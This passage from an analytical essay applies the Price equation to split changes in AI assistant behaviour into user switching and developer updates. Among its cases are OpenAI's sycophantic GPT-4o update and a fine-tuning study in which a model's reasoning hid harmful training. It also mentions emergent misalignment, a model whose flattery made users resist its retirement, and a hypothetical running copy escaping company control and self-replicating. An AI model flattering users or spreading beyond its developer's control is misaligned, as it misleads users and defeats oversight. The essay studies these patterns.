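Further training can also change traits unintentionally. Kaplan describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model to write insecure computer code, and it began to give disturbing answers to unrelated questions, such as that AI should enslave humanity. In his own experiments, Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. One of the models could reason before answering. Its answers became steadily worse as the harmful share rose when reasoning was switched off, but looked normal with reasoning on, even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful. A company that turned off reasoning to save money might therefore expose a change from an earlier update.

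These results weaken the case that selection will build up traits no developer measures. If training for one purpose disturbs other traits, unmeasured traits may not last long enough for selection to build them up. We don't know how often ordinary updates have this effect, because Kaplan used small models and deliberately harmful advice.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented in-place update made GPT-4o flatter its users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each update, developers start with a base model and train it on examples of ideal answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

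For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes the combination weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so their feedback probably made the sycophancy worse.

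OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. The model did well on the standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users who got the new version with those of other users. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but their worries were mostly about tone and style. OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts against the users' approval and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

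The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. OpenAI expected the effect to be subtle and didn't announce it. But besides flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users got the old version back before paying users.

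OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had given too much weight to short-term feedback. It adds that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning for OpenAI to release a model whose goals differed so clearly from the ones the company wanted. OpenAI's published guidelines tell the model not to be sycophantic.

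Almost all of this was transformational change. ChatGPT became more flattering, then somewhat less so when the system prompt changed, and then returned to its earlier behaviour. None of this required users to switch to another chatbot. The A/B test involved some sorting, since OpenAI compared two versions and kept the one users seemed to like. But the flattery came from training, and OpenAI then gave the version it kept to everyone.

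Someone who expected user approval to make chatbots more flattering would have predicted the direction of change correctly, but the change came from OpenAI updating its own chatbot rather than from flattering chatbots displacing blunt ones. OpenAI could therefore undo it in a day. If a flattering rival had taken its users, restoring an old version would not have reversed the loss.

### How GPT-4o was replaced, and who objected

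When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Some paying customers objected because they wanted more time to move their work to the new model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. OpenAI restored it. In January 2026, the company announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13 because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day (OpenAI, 2026). According to OpenAI's help page, business and education customers could keep it in their own customised chatbots until April 3.

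GPT-4o's fall to 0.1% was variational, because users moved from it to other models. The fall isn't clear evidence that they thought GPT-4o was worse, because OpenAI had made newer models the default and anyone who wanted GPT-4o had to select it.

VentureBeat reported that one critic, Terre, argued the campaign to save GPT-4o was itself a sign of danger, because the model had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement. This resembles Hendrycks's argument that AI systems that are hard to give up will last longer. GPT-4o's warmth seems to have helped it last, but only for about six more months.

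OpenAI says that the complaints directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had improved personalities and let users adjust the models' warmth. If so, the preference for warmth affected later models because designers responded to it, even though the model people campaigned for lost nearly all its users.

GPT-4o lasted longer in the API. OpenAI's *Deprecations* records that the company announced on November 18, 2025 that it would retire the model's moving alias, "chatgpt-4o-latest", and removed it on February 17, 2026. Two dated snapshots were still available in early December 2026. OpenAI will shut them down on January 14, 2027, after giving three months' notice.

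### What developers promise when they retire a model

A deprecated model still works, but its developer plans to withdraw it. OpenAI's current policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models, at least three for specialised versions, and as little as two weeks for previews. The policy allows shorter notice for safety or legal reasons. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models.

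Whether retiring a model amounts to selection depends on why it is retired. Anthropic says it retires models to make room for new ones, so a model may disappear mainly because it is old. In September 2025 OpenAI said it was withdrawing a group of older models whose use was declining. That is closer to selection, because it removed unpopular models, but we would still need to know which traits made them unpopular.

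Unlike extinction, a model's retirement also need not be permanent, because its weights can be saved. Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights of its retired models for the long term and hopes to make past models publicly available again.

Requests for an Anthropic model fail once the company has retired it. OpenAI's retired models also stop accepting requests through its standard API, and Google Cloud, Google's platform for businesses, warns of errors when models reach their retirement dates. Customers then have to choose a replacement, which could come from a competitor.

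On the Gemini API, however, Google often redirects requests for retired models to newer ones. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on August 13, 2026, and by October 8 it was sending requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which reproduces Google's announcements, shows that since December 1 Google has also sent requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash. In these cases, a new model has replaced the old one, but customers who do nothing keep the same supplier and the same model name in their software, so for them the retirement is an in-place update.

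## How does the Price equation separate sorting from change within lineages?

Several of these routes usually operate at once, so a year's change in average behaviour is likely to be partly variational and partly transformational. The Price equation, which George Price published in two papers in 1970 and 1972, splits the total into one number for each kind of change.

Price thought his equation should apply beyond genes, for example to a shopper who picks the good apples from a grocer's stock. Mann (2025) points out in *The Price Equation Since Price* that each apple is then its own descendant. *Chemical Heredity as Group Selection at the Molecular Level* (2018) lists four things the calculation needs, and reproduction isn't one of them: an earlier population, a later population, the trait value of every member of both, and a mapping that traces each later member to an earlier one. Borgstede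 (2023), in *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings*, extends this kind of split to repeated measurements of one individual, and says the things measured may be technical systems. So when a maker updates an AI assistant, the new version can count as the descendant of the earlier one.

### From two averages to two terms

Let q be a lineage's share of the population at the earlier date and z its trait value. A prime marks the later date, so q′ and z′ are the later share and trait value, and Δ stands for the change between the dates. Σ means "add up over all the lineages". The average trait is Σ qz before and Σ q′z′ after, so the change in the average is

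Δz̄ = Σ q′z′ − Σ qz.

Now add and subtract Σ q′z, the average the population would have had if the shares had changed while every lineage kept its old trait:

Δz̄ = (Σ q′z − Σ qz) + (Σ q′z′ − Σ q′z).

Collecting the terms in each bracket gives the Price equation:

Δz̄ = Σ (Δq)z + Σ q′(Δz).

The first term, sorting, multiplies each lineage's change in share by its initial trait value. The second, within-lineage change, multiplies each lineage's change in trait value by its final share. Frank and Godsoe (2020), in *The generalized Price equation*, describe this as the chain rule for differences, in which the shares change first while the traits stay fixed, and then the traits change while the shares are held at their final values.

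The later share q′ is the fraction of the later population that comes from a given lineage, whatever traits its members have by then. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, insists on this definition because it is easy to mistakenly count the later members that have a certain trait. If a parent 160 centimetres tall has a child who grows to 170, the child still counts towards the 160-centimetre parent's lineage.

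Godfrey-Smith's population of two large and two small organisms illustrates the separation. The large ones left more young, but average size stayed the same. A large organism scores 1 and a small one scores 0. The large pair made up half of the parents and produced three of the four young, so their share rose from 0.5 to 0.75, and the sorting term is 0.25 × 1 = +0.25. Only two of those three young were large, so the average score in their lineage fell from 1 to 2/3, and the within-lineage term is 0.75 × (−1/3) = −0.25. The small pair's lineage scores 0 throughout and adds nothing to either term, so the two terms cancel.

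### The covariance form

Biologists more often write the equation in terms of fitness. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, defines a lineage's fitness w as its later share divided by its earlier share, q′/q. A lineage that doubles its share has a fitness of 2, and one that disappears has a fitness of 0. The average fitness, with each lineage counted by its earlier share, is always 1. Replacing q′ with qw turns the equation into

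Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz).

(Authors who define fitness as a number of descendants have to divide both terms by the average fitness.)

Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and the trait. It is positive if lineages with high trait values tended to gain share, negative if they tended to lose it, and zero if there was no overall tendency. E(wΔz) is the average change within lineages, weighted by each lineage's share of the later population.

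Most biologists call the first term "selection" and the second "transmission". Under Vrba and Gould's distinction, the first term is only sorting, because it records which lineages gained share but not why. "Transmission" is also too narrow a name for the second term, which Frank describes as everything left over after subtracting the first.

Price also rewrote the covariance as a slope multiplied by a variance, β × Var(z). The slope β measures how steeply fitness rises or falls with the trait, and the variance measures how much the lineages differ. Gardner finds Darwin's basic argument in this product, because it is zero unless the lineages vary and the variation is associated with fitness. Because the two terms are multiplied, a strong preference among nearly identical assistants can produce as little sorting as a weak preference among very different ones. According to *The early rise and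 spread of evolutionary game theory*, Price told the biologist W. D. Hamilton in 1973 that the equation was less useful than he had thought, because it didn't distinguish selection pressure from the properties of the population.

### Three assistants

Suppose three assistants, A, B and C, make up the whole market. Each assistant's sycophancy rate is the proportion of test conversations in which it agrees with a user who is wrong. A year later, their shares of use and their sycophancy rates have changed.

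| Assistant | Share before | Share after | Rate before | Rate after | Sorting | Within-lineage change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.10 | +0.01 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0 | −0.02 |
| All | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.21 | 0.14 | −0.01 | −0.06 |

The average rate fell by 0.07. Part of the fall came from sorting, because a tenth of the market moved from A, with a rate of 0.20, to B, with a rate of 0.10. This changed the average by 0.1 × (0.10 − 0.20) = −0.01. The rest came from change within lineages. A's maker halved its rate from 0.20 to 0.10, and C's maker cut its rate by a quarter, from 0.40 to 0.30. Weighted by the new market shares of A (0.4) and C (0.2), these cuts changed the average by 0.4 × (−0.10) + 0.2 × (−0.10) = −0.06. Sorting therefore accounts for one seventh of the improvement, and changes to assistants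 that people were already using account for six sevenths.

The covariance form gives the same result. The fitnesses of A, B and C are 0.8, 1.33 and 1, and their covariance with the old rates is −0.01.

It would be easy to get this badly wrong by grouping the assistants by their behaviour. Assistants with a rate of 0.10 had 30% of the market at the start and 80% at the end, which looks like a sweeping victory for honest assistants. But half of that 80% is A, which joined the group because its maker changed it. The equation avoids the mistake because it follows each assistant by name. (Counting every updated version as a new individual would produce a different split from the same figures.)

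By contrast, a survey that counts each assistant once cannot detect sorting among products that stay on the market. Each of the three assistants has a share of one third at both dates, so the sorting term is zero however many users switch. Detecting this sorting requires data on how much people use each assistant.

"One seventh" makes sense only because both terms have the same sign, in this case negative. If Mann's shopper takes the best of three apples, with qualities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, average quality rises by 0.4. If the shopper's rough handling also takes 0.05 off every apple, the total gain is 0.35, and sorting is 114% of it. In Godfrey-Smith's population, the total change is zero, so the percentage is undefined. It is safer to report both terms than to report one as a share of the total.

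### Who gets credit for the overlap?

The derivation could have taken another route. Instead of the average for new shares and old traits, we could add and subtract Σ qz′, the average for old shares and new traits. The result is

Δz̄ = Σ (Δq)z′ + Σ q(Δz).

This is equally exact. Frank derives it alongside the standard form and reports that the philosopher Samir Okasha strongly favours it. For the three assistants, sorting now contributes −0.1 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0, because A and B finished the year with the same rate. Within-lineage change is 0.5 × (−0.10) + 0.2 × (−0.10) = −0.07.

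The two forms differ in how they treat the tenth of the market that moved from A to B. Suppose it consists of the same users throughout. Their rate fell from 0.20 to 0.10 over the year. Switching to B was enough to cause that drop, but A's update would also have brought them to 0.10 if they had stayed. The standard form attributes the drop to the switch, while the alternative attributes it to the update. This changes the split between the two terms by 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.01.

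Writing out the change in full puts this overlap in a term of its own, called the interaction:

Δz̄ = Σ (Δq)z + Σ q(Δz) + Σ (Δq)(Δz)

−0.07 = −0.01 − 0.07 + 0.01.

The first two terms both count the moved tenth, so the interaction term has to add 0.01 back. A later paper in Frank's series, *Natural selection. VI. Partitioning the information in fitness and characters* (2013), shows that the standard form comes from merging the interaction term with the within-lineage term. Merging it with the sorting term gives the alternative form.

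The order of events sometimes determines which form is right. If the users left A in March and its maker updated it in October, they switched from a more sycophantic assistant to a less sycophantic one, and the standard form describes what happened. If the update came first, the later switch from A to B made no difference to the average, and the alternative is right. Someone with monthly figures could apply the standard form to each month and add up the results. This would reduce the ambiguity, because fewer switches and updates would fall in the same interval.

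In other cases the choice depends on what one wants to know. The alternative's second term measures the change the updates would have caused if nobody had switched. Okasha likes the alternative because it keeps fitness out of that term. Frank thinks this is useful for a process that acts regardless of success, such as biased mutation. A law that made every company remove the same fault from its assistant might be comparable.

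The sorting term in the alternative form also counts only differences that last to the end of the interval. If a flattering chatbot gains users from a blunt one but their successors are equally polite, the sorting term is still nonzero in the standard form but zero in the alternative.

The alternative works badly when lineages die out. Frank imagines a population in which very sick individuals never reproduce, but their offspring would have been very unusual. Weighting by the old shares counts these imaginary offspring in full, although the real population contains none of them. The same problem arises when a maker withdraws an assistant in June, because there is no December version to test. In the standard form the assistant's later share is zero, so nobody needs to guess how it would have changed. Frank sees no reason to commit to one form in advance, which seems sensible as long as anyone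 who quotes a figure says which form they used.

### New assistants

Price's original framework assumes that every later member comes from an earlier one, but companies often launch assistants that have no predecessor. Frank gives a simplified version of an extension by the biologist Benjamin Kerr and Godfrey-Smith that allows for such newcomers. If newcomers make up a fraction p of the later population, the extended equation multiplies the two usual terms by 1 − p and adds a third term, which is p times the difference between the newcomers' average and the old average (newcomers' minus old).

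Suppose a new assistant, D, has a rate of 0.30 and takes a tenth of the market in the same year, drawing evenly on the other three. The final average is then 0.156 instead of 0.14. Within-lineage change contributes −0.054. Sorting among the old assistants contributes −0.009 and D's arrival contributes +0.009, so these two cancel out.

Mann instead puts a newcomer's effect in the second term, along with everything else that isn't selection among the original members. That is a valid way to divide the change, but it would be misleading here because D changed the average by taking users from other assistants, which didn't require any existing assistant to change. Adding D's effect to that of the updates would make variational change look transformational.

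### "A mathematical tautology"

The Price equation follows from adding and subtracting the same quantity, so it holds for any two populations linked by a suitable mapping, even if users choose their assistants at random. Some critics think an equation this general can't teach us anything. Frank quotes Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield, who wrote in *SuperCooperators* (2011) that the equation was "the mathematical equivalent of a tautology". They complained that people who use it can wrongly believe they have built a model of a system. The economist Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's quip that to win, you have to score one more goal than your opponent.

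Frank replies that he called the equation a mathematical tautology himself in 1995, and didn't mean it as an insult. He meant that it expresses one quantity in two equivalent ways, as much of mathematics does. Splitting a total variance into components doesn't add any facts either, but it can reveal something that isn't apparent from the total. He concedes that other methods can solve every problem the equation solves, and that it is the wrong tool for many problems. Gardner adds that Cruyff's answer is what a child needs to hear if she doesn't yet know what counts as winning. He thinks we can likewise learn from the equation what selection is, though not what it will do.

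The critics are right that the equation explains nothing by itself, but Frank's modest defence is enough to justify using it on AI. When an average sycophancy rate falls, the split shows whether to study the customers or the engineers. For the three assistants, the standard form points mostly to the engineers. To learn why A's maker cut its rate, one would still have to look at what the company did. (It may have chosen the best of several trial versions, in which case there was sorting inside the company too.)

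Okasha and Otsuka, in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, argue that the two terms have a causal meaning only if we add substantive causal assumptions. How to do this is still disputed. Glymour (2026), in *The Price Equation and Causal Interpretation*, objects that their argument appeals to cases with hidden common causes and then ignores those causes for simplicity. Hidden common causes are a serious worry when the equation is applied to AI. A well-funded company might make its assistant both less sycophantic and faster, and users might choose it only for its speed. Low sycophancy would then covary with success, even though sycophancy had no effect on users' choices.

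### Prices, defaults and luck

The sorting term for the three assistants is −0.01, but this doesn't show that users dislike sycophancy. C was the most sycophantic and lost nothing. Price would fit the pattern better than sycophancy if A was the most expensive, B the cheapest and C in between. B may also have gained because a phone maker made it the default assistant, or because a large employer signed a contract with its maker. The sorting term would be the same in each case.

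Luck can also make the first term positive. Mann notes that a shopper who picks an apple at random and happens to get the best one produces the same positive first term as a careful shopper. Gardner's remedy is to replace realised fitness with expected fitness, averaged over everything that might have happened. This requires a model of how users choose, because the shares only show what did happen.

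One way to begin separating the causes is to include a rival explanation, such as price, in the calculation. Let y be an assistant's price, and find the straight-line formula that best predicts fitness from sycophancy and price together. The sorting term then becomes

Cov(w, z) = β₁Var(z) + β₂Cov(y, z),

where β₁ is the slope for sycophancy among assistants of equal price, and β₂ is the slope for price among equally sycophantic ones. The second part is the sorting that arises because sycophantic assistants happen to be dearer or cheaper than others. Frank regards this kind of analysis as a natural extension of the Price equation. It still can't allow for causes that nobody measured.

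It also needs many lineages. With three assistants, a formula that has a constant and two slopes will normally fit the data perfectly, whatever the truth is. Van Veelen (2024) explains in *The Generalized Price Equation* why complete data don't solve this problem. Suppose one of two organisms has a certain gene and leaves two offspring, while the other lacks it and leaves none. The slope is 2, but the gene may have had no effect. Or suppose a doctor has complete records of everyone born in Britain over a few years with a one-in-a-million disorder. There are still too few patients to say much about the next patient's chances. An AI market may have hundreds of millions of users but only a handful of widely used assistants, so we would learn little about which traits win users, even from perfect usage figures.

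An experiment can rule out price and defaults as explanations for why users stay. A company could randomly assign users to two versions of its assistant that differ only in sycophancy, then count how many stay with each. OpenAI's A/B test before the GPT-4o update of April 2025 resembled this experiment, but the new version differed from the old one in several ways.

### One interval at a time

The Price equation describes the change between two dates. To apply it to the following year, we would need that year's fitnesses and changes within lineages, which the equation doesn't provide. Biologists call this a lack of dynamic sufficiency. Frank thinks it is wrong to criticize the equation in particular for this, since the standard models of population genetics can predict further ahead only because they assume more, such as fixed fitnesses for each gene. With the same assumptions, the Price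 equation would predict equally well.

Suppose another tenth of the market moves from A to B in the second year. This is the same shift as in the first year, but the sorting term is now zero because A and B have the same rate. If the tenth leaves C instead, sorting lowers the average by 0.02, twice as much as in the first year.

We also can't safely carry over the slope to another population. In an example of van Veelen's, a trait can be 0, ½ or 1, and fitness depends on the square of the trait. If the population contains only the two lower values, the slope is 1. If it contains only the two higher ones, the slope is 3, even though the rule connecting the trait to fitness is the same. He therefore proposes a family of Price-like equations, from which researchers would choose the one that fits their data. Gardner points out that the original equation doesn't assume a straight-line relationship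 and gives the right amount of selection with or without one. These positions are compatible, because the sorting term is correct for the interval it describes, but the slope may not hold for a population with a different make-up. The commentary *Embracing the complexity of cooperation* observes that van Veelen's method doesn't predict the outcome of selection either.

The change that the two terms describe can also shift the balance between them. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (Frank, 2011) gives the example of a harmful gene that mutation keeps producing. While the gene is common, selection against it is much stronger than mutation. As the gene becomes rarer, selection has fewer carriers to act on, until the two forces are equal and the gene's frequency settles. Selection would therefore appear dominant if measured early, but only equal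 to mutation if measured later. The one seventh in the assistant example could change too, for instance if the three makers copied each other's improvements until their assistants were equally sycophantic.

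## Is an updated model the same individual or a new one?

In the example of the three assistants, sorting accounted for one seventh of the fall in sycophancy. That figure assumes that assistant A was still the same assistant after its maker retrained it. If the retrained A was a new assistant replacing the old one, the same market data give a different split. We therefore have to decide whether an updated model counts as the same individual before we can say how much of a change was variational.

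For people, it is easy to decide what counts as the individual. *The Pando Problem*, an essay about individuality in AI, gives the example of the mountaineer Reinhold Messner. Nobody who reads that he reached the summit of Everest asks whether his body or his mind got there. A similar question makes sense for an AI system, because its weights, name and running program can be separated.

### Four things to count

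An "individual" could be a running copy, a fixed set of weights, a named product such as ChatGPT, or a whole model family, such as Anthropic's Claude models.

| Individual | Birth | Death | Copying | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running copy | A computer loads the weights. | The company shuts the copy down. | Another computer loads the same weights. | The copy responds to its current conversation, but its weights stay fixed. |
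| Set of weights | Developers save the result of a round of training. | Nobody has the file any more. | Someone loads or downloads the file, which makes this individual more widespread. | None, because different weights are a different individual. |
| Named product | A company launches it. | The company withdraws it. | The company offers the same system under a second name. | Every update changes it. |
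| Model family | A company releases the first model in a line. | The company abandons the line. | Another company starts its own line from published weights. | New models join, old ones leave, and users move between them. |

An in-place update stops every running copy of a model and replaces one set of weights with another. The product continues but changes. The model family changes less, since it usually contains other models that stay the same.

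A retirement can also be a death on one count and not on another, as when GPT-4o left ChatGPT but stayed in the API.

### Recounting the three assistants

In that example, A's market share fell from 0.5 to 0.4 and its rate fell from 0.20 to 0.10. B's share rose from 0.3 to 0.4 and its rate stayed at 0.10. C's share stayed at 0.2 and its rate fell from 0.40 to 0.30.

Suppose instead that every version is an individual and nobody recorded which version came from which. The old A and C then count as exits, the new A and C count as entrants, and only B is present at both dates. Since no individual changed, within-lineage change is zero. Removing the old A and C leaves only B and lowers the average from 0.21 to 0.10, a change of −0.11. The new A and C then take 60% of the market with an average rate of about 0.167, which raises the overall average by 0.04. The total change is still −0.07, but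 the exits now account for 11/7 of it.

The new A and C have no recorded ancestors, so we need the extension of the Price equation that we used for the newcomer D. *Generalization of the Price Equation for Evolutionary Change* (Kerr and Godfrey-Smith, 2009) starts from the connections between earlier and later members, and allows any pattern of connections. An earlier member with no connections to later ones left no descendants, and a later member with no connections to earlier ones is a newcomer. The original Price equation is a special case of this extension.

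In Frank's simplified version, the newcomers' share is now 0.6. The survivor, B, contributes 0.4 × (0.10 − 0.21) = −0.044, all of it from sorting, and the newcomers contribute 0.6 × (0.167 − 0.21) = −0.026. Entry now lowers the average instead of raising it, because the formula compares the newcomers with the old market's average of 0.21 rather than with B's rate of 0.10.

Ecologists make a similar calculation when they compare two sites, where it may make no sense to call one site's species the ancestors of the other's. Frank (2012) describes how Fox and Kerr separate the species found at only one site from those found at both, then check whether the missing species contributed more or less than average. The missing assistants, the old A and C, were worse than average, with a combined rate of 0.257.

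These results depend less on what we call an "individual" than on the ancestry we record. If we call the new A a new individual but record that it descends from the old A, we get the original −0.01 and −0.06 back. The figures would be different if A's maker had thrown away its old model and built the new A from B's published weights. If we traced ancestry through the weights, B's lineage would have grown from 0.3 to 0.8 of the market, and sorting would be −0.05.

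| What we trace | Sorting | Within-lineage change | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named products | −0.01 | −0.06 | 0 |
| Companies, if one company makes both A and B | 0 | −0.07 | 0 |
| Weights, if the new A came from B's weights | −0.05 | −0.02 | 0 |
| Versions with no recorded ancestry | −0.044 | 0 | −0.026 |

In the second row, sorting is zero because A and B together have 80% of the market at both dates. Users still move from A to B, but they now move within one company. Frank points out that we can apply the Price equation again within each group. The company that makes A and B contributes −0.05 to the total, of which −0.01 comes from users switching between its products and −0.04 from the retraining of A. Counting by company and counting by product therefore agree, provided we keep both levels.

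### Models with several parents

Models often have more than one ancestor. Developers can merge two models by averaging their weights. A distilled model imitates an older one, but its starting weights and other training data may come from elsewhere. The internet also now contains a lot of text written by chatbots, so a model trained on it learns a little from many of them. This is probably why some later chatbots have told users that they were ChatGPT.

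Frank's definitions allow a later member to descend partly from several earlier ones, each of which gets credit for a fraction of it. The difficulty is choosing the fractions. Suppose models P and Q each have half the market, with sycophancy rates of 0.10 and 0.30. Model R, with a rate of 0.16, descends from both and replaces them, so the average rate falls from 0.20 to 0.16. If P and Q each get half the credit for R, neither lineage has gained share, so sorting is zero and within-lineage change is −0.04. If P gets 70% and Q gets 30%, sorting is 0.2 × 0.10 − 0.2 × 0.30 = −0.04, and within-lineage change is zero.

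For a merged model, the natural fractions are the proportions in which the developers averaged the weights, but distillation has no equivalent. The fractions must still be based on how the developers made R rather than on how it turned out. If we chose 70% and 30% because R's rate lies at exactly that point between its parents' rates, within-lineage change would be zero by construction, whatever happened in training. When nobody knows the fractions, we can only report the split for a range of them.

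### Growth, reproduction and metamorphosis

Botanists have a similar problem with plants that clone themselves. Hundreds or thousands of apparently separate quaking aspens may be stems growing from a single root system. Botanists call each stem a ramet, and everything that grew from one seed a genet. When another stem comes up, it isn't obvious whether the aspen has reproduced or just grown.

A dandelion can produce seeds that are clones of itself. In 1977, the biologist Daniel Janzen held that all the plants that grow from them are scattered parts of one individual, "a very large tree with no investment in trunk" (discussed in Godfrey-Smith 2018, *Individuals*). By the same reasoning, a model with a thousand running copies is one individual, and starting another thousand makes it bigger.

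Godfrey-Smith objects that if a clone counted as one individual, bacteria would not reproduce when they divide. On that view, if one strain in a dish spread because it could tolerate a toxin, this would not be natural selection. He adds that clones don't stay identical, because mutations accumulate as cells divide.

The first objection doesn't much affect the measurement of sorting. If one open-weight model displaces another on thousands of computers, its share rises by the same amount whether we call this growth or reproduction. The second objection matters as soon as people fine-tune their copies, because counting all the copies as one individual then hides differences that selection could act on.

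One way to tell reproduction from growth is to look for a bottleneck, a stage at which the life cycle narrows to a single cell. Development then starts afresh, so a small mutation at that stage can affect the whole organism. A dandelion seed passes through such a stage, but an aspen shoot only partly does. By analogy, a model trained from scratch is like a seed, and a fine-tuned model, which starts with all of its predecessor's weights, is more like a shoot. I wouldn't rely much on this analogy, because Godfrey-Smith uses bottlenecks for organisms made of parts that can reproduce themselves. He doubts that they help with "scaffolded reproducers" such as genes and viruses, which need outside machinery to copy them. Model weights are more like these than like trees, because they need computers and usually engineers to copy them.

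His remarks on metamorphosis are more useful for in-place updates. An animal may lose most of its cells in metamorphosis, so the adult looks like a fresh start, but one caterpillar can become only one butterfly. Without multiplication, fitness can differ only if the population keeps shrinking.

An in-place update also replaces one version of a product with a single new version. The product may gain users afterwards, but the update gives it no extra descendants. This is a reason to treat such an update as transformational even if we count the new version as a new individual.

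### Deer, genes and chatbots

In the 1970s, the biologist Michael Ghiselin and the philosopher David Hull argued that a species is an individual, not a kind. Gold is a kind, because any atom with 79 protons is gold wherever it formed. A species has a beginning and an end, and its organisms are its parts. If birds just like dodos evolved on another planet, they would not be dodos. On this view, belonging to a lineage depends on descent, not resemblance. A successor built from GPT-4o would continue its lineage even if it behaved quite differently, but a rival's chatbot that happened to behave exactly like GPT-4o would not.

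Hull also distinguished replicators from interactors, two roles that the word "individual" can obscure. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) explains, a replicator passes on its structure directly, while an interactor is a cohesive whole that deals with its environment and whose success affects which replicators spread. When a fast deer escapes a wolf, the deer is the interactor and its genes are the replicators.

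With AI, the weights are the obvious replicator. The product is the better candidate for the interactor, since users respond to all of it, including its price and system prompt. So we don't have to choose one of the two for every purpose. But a popular chatbot can have its weights replaced in an update, whereas a deer that escapes a predator still has the same genes. In Hull's account, natural selection requires that interactors' success cause replicators to spread. A hosted chatbot's success can do this only while the company keeps the weights or builds on them.

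### Can AI systems be Darwinian individuals?

Godfrey-Smith calls anything that takes part in evolution by natural selection a Darwinian individual. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, the evolutionary biologist Rainey (2026) says that today's large language models are not Darwinian individuals and describes them as showing "persistence without descent". Retraining lets them accumulate improvements within a lineage, but they don't reproduce. To form Darwinian populations of their own, they would need to replicate, vary and pass on their differences.

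He also considers larger units that include people. If each child received an AI derived from the ones its parents used, families together with their AIs could vary and leave descendants. Businesses vary and compete but don't ordinarily reproduce. If a company stored its routines and knowledge in a portable AI system, people could copy that system into new companies, which would resemble their parent.

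Rainey's description suits ChatGPT, which persists under one name through many updates, better than it suits open-weight models. People download open-weight models, fine-tune them and publish the results, so one model can have many descendants that differ. These models depend on people and computers to copy them, but Godfrey-Smith counts viruses as reproducers even though they depend on cells. Rainey acknowledges that it is unclear what should count as reproduction in an artefact.

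Running copies of a hosted model share one company's weights, which makes them much like the cells of a body. Godfrey-Smith describes those cells as partly "de-Darwinized". They are nearly identical, and a cell that outgrows its neighbours usually leaves no descendants once the body dies. Rainey's example of cells that escaped this limit is a cancer that began in one dog and now passes between dogs as its own lineage. A running copy that escaped its company's control and kept copying itself would be comparable.

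### Is the choice only a convention?

Even if all these counts are correct, the choice between them matters, because some rules for matching later members to earlier ones lead to worse predictions than others. *Individuality and Aggregativity* explores the idea that some evolving things, perhaps including dandelions, aren't individuals at all. The Price equation would still apply to them, because it needs only a matching rule.

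Counting versions without their ancestry works poorly. The old, sycophantic versions of A and C disappeared because their makers updated them, and C lost no market share. Without ancestry, though, both versions seem to have died out, which suggests that a new sycophantic assistant would fail too. Counting this way also means discarding the old A's record, which is probably a good guide to much of the new A's behaviour.

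*Plant individuality* (Clarke 2012) uses the Price equation to show what can go wrong when botanists count clonal plants. All the *Hydrilla* plants in Florida are female and can't produce seeds, yet they have spread enough to choke the state's waterways. A botanist who counts only new genets, which grow from sexually produced seeds, has to give these plants a fitness of zero.

Botanists who count only genets can also make false forecasts when the stems within a genet differ and compete, because they miss that competition or record it as change within the genet. An analyst can make the same mistake if one AI company makes both A and B. Users moving from A to B accounted for −0.01 of the −0.05 change in the company's average, but an analyst who looks only at that average might attribute the whole change to retraining and expect as much again next year. A and B now have the same rate, so another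 such move would not change the average.

Counting only stems can produce correct forecasts without revealing the cause. Clarke imagines a mutation that makes a stem grow faster by taking resources from the stems connected to it. The mutant outgrows its neighbours, but groups with many mutants run short of resources and do badly, so the mutation becomes rarer overall. Similarly, a reckless assistant might take users from its maker's more cautious products while damaging the maker's reputation, so that companies with many reckless assistants lose customers. Clarke recommends measuring selection at each level where there is reason to think it acts.

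What happens when a company withdraws a version is another test. Suppose a hospital's scheduling assistant exaggerates how urgent its requests are, and the supplier replaces it with a new model under the same name. Whether the habit survives depends on its cause:

- If it comes from the old weights and the new model doesn't derive from them, it will disappear from this product but remain in any other product that uses those weights.
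- If it comes from the system prompt, it will probably survive the change of model.
- If it comes from the supplier's training data, it may reappear in the supplier's next models, whatever their names.

It is therefore best to trace the weights in the first case, the product in the second and the model family in the third. Engineers can often find out which case applies, for example by running the old weights with a different system prompt. The hospital's staff, its software connections and perhaps the assistant's saved memories stay with the product in all three cases. The named product is a sensible default for tracing changes in what users encounter, but someone trying to remove a fault has to trace whatever carries it.

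## Does selection inside training count?

When the maker of assistant A halved the assistant's sycophancy rate, the change was transformational for users, because the product they already had behaved differently. But the maker may have trained three new versions and released only the best one. In that case, part of the improvement would have come from sorting versions inside the laboratory.

### How developers improve a model

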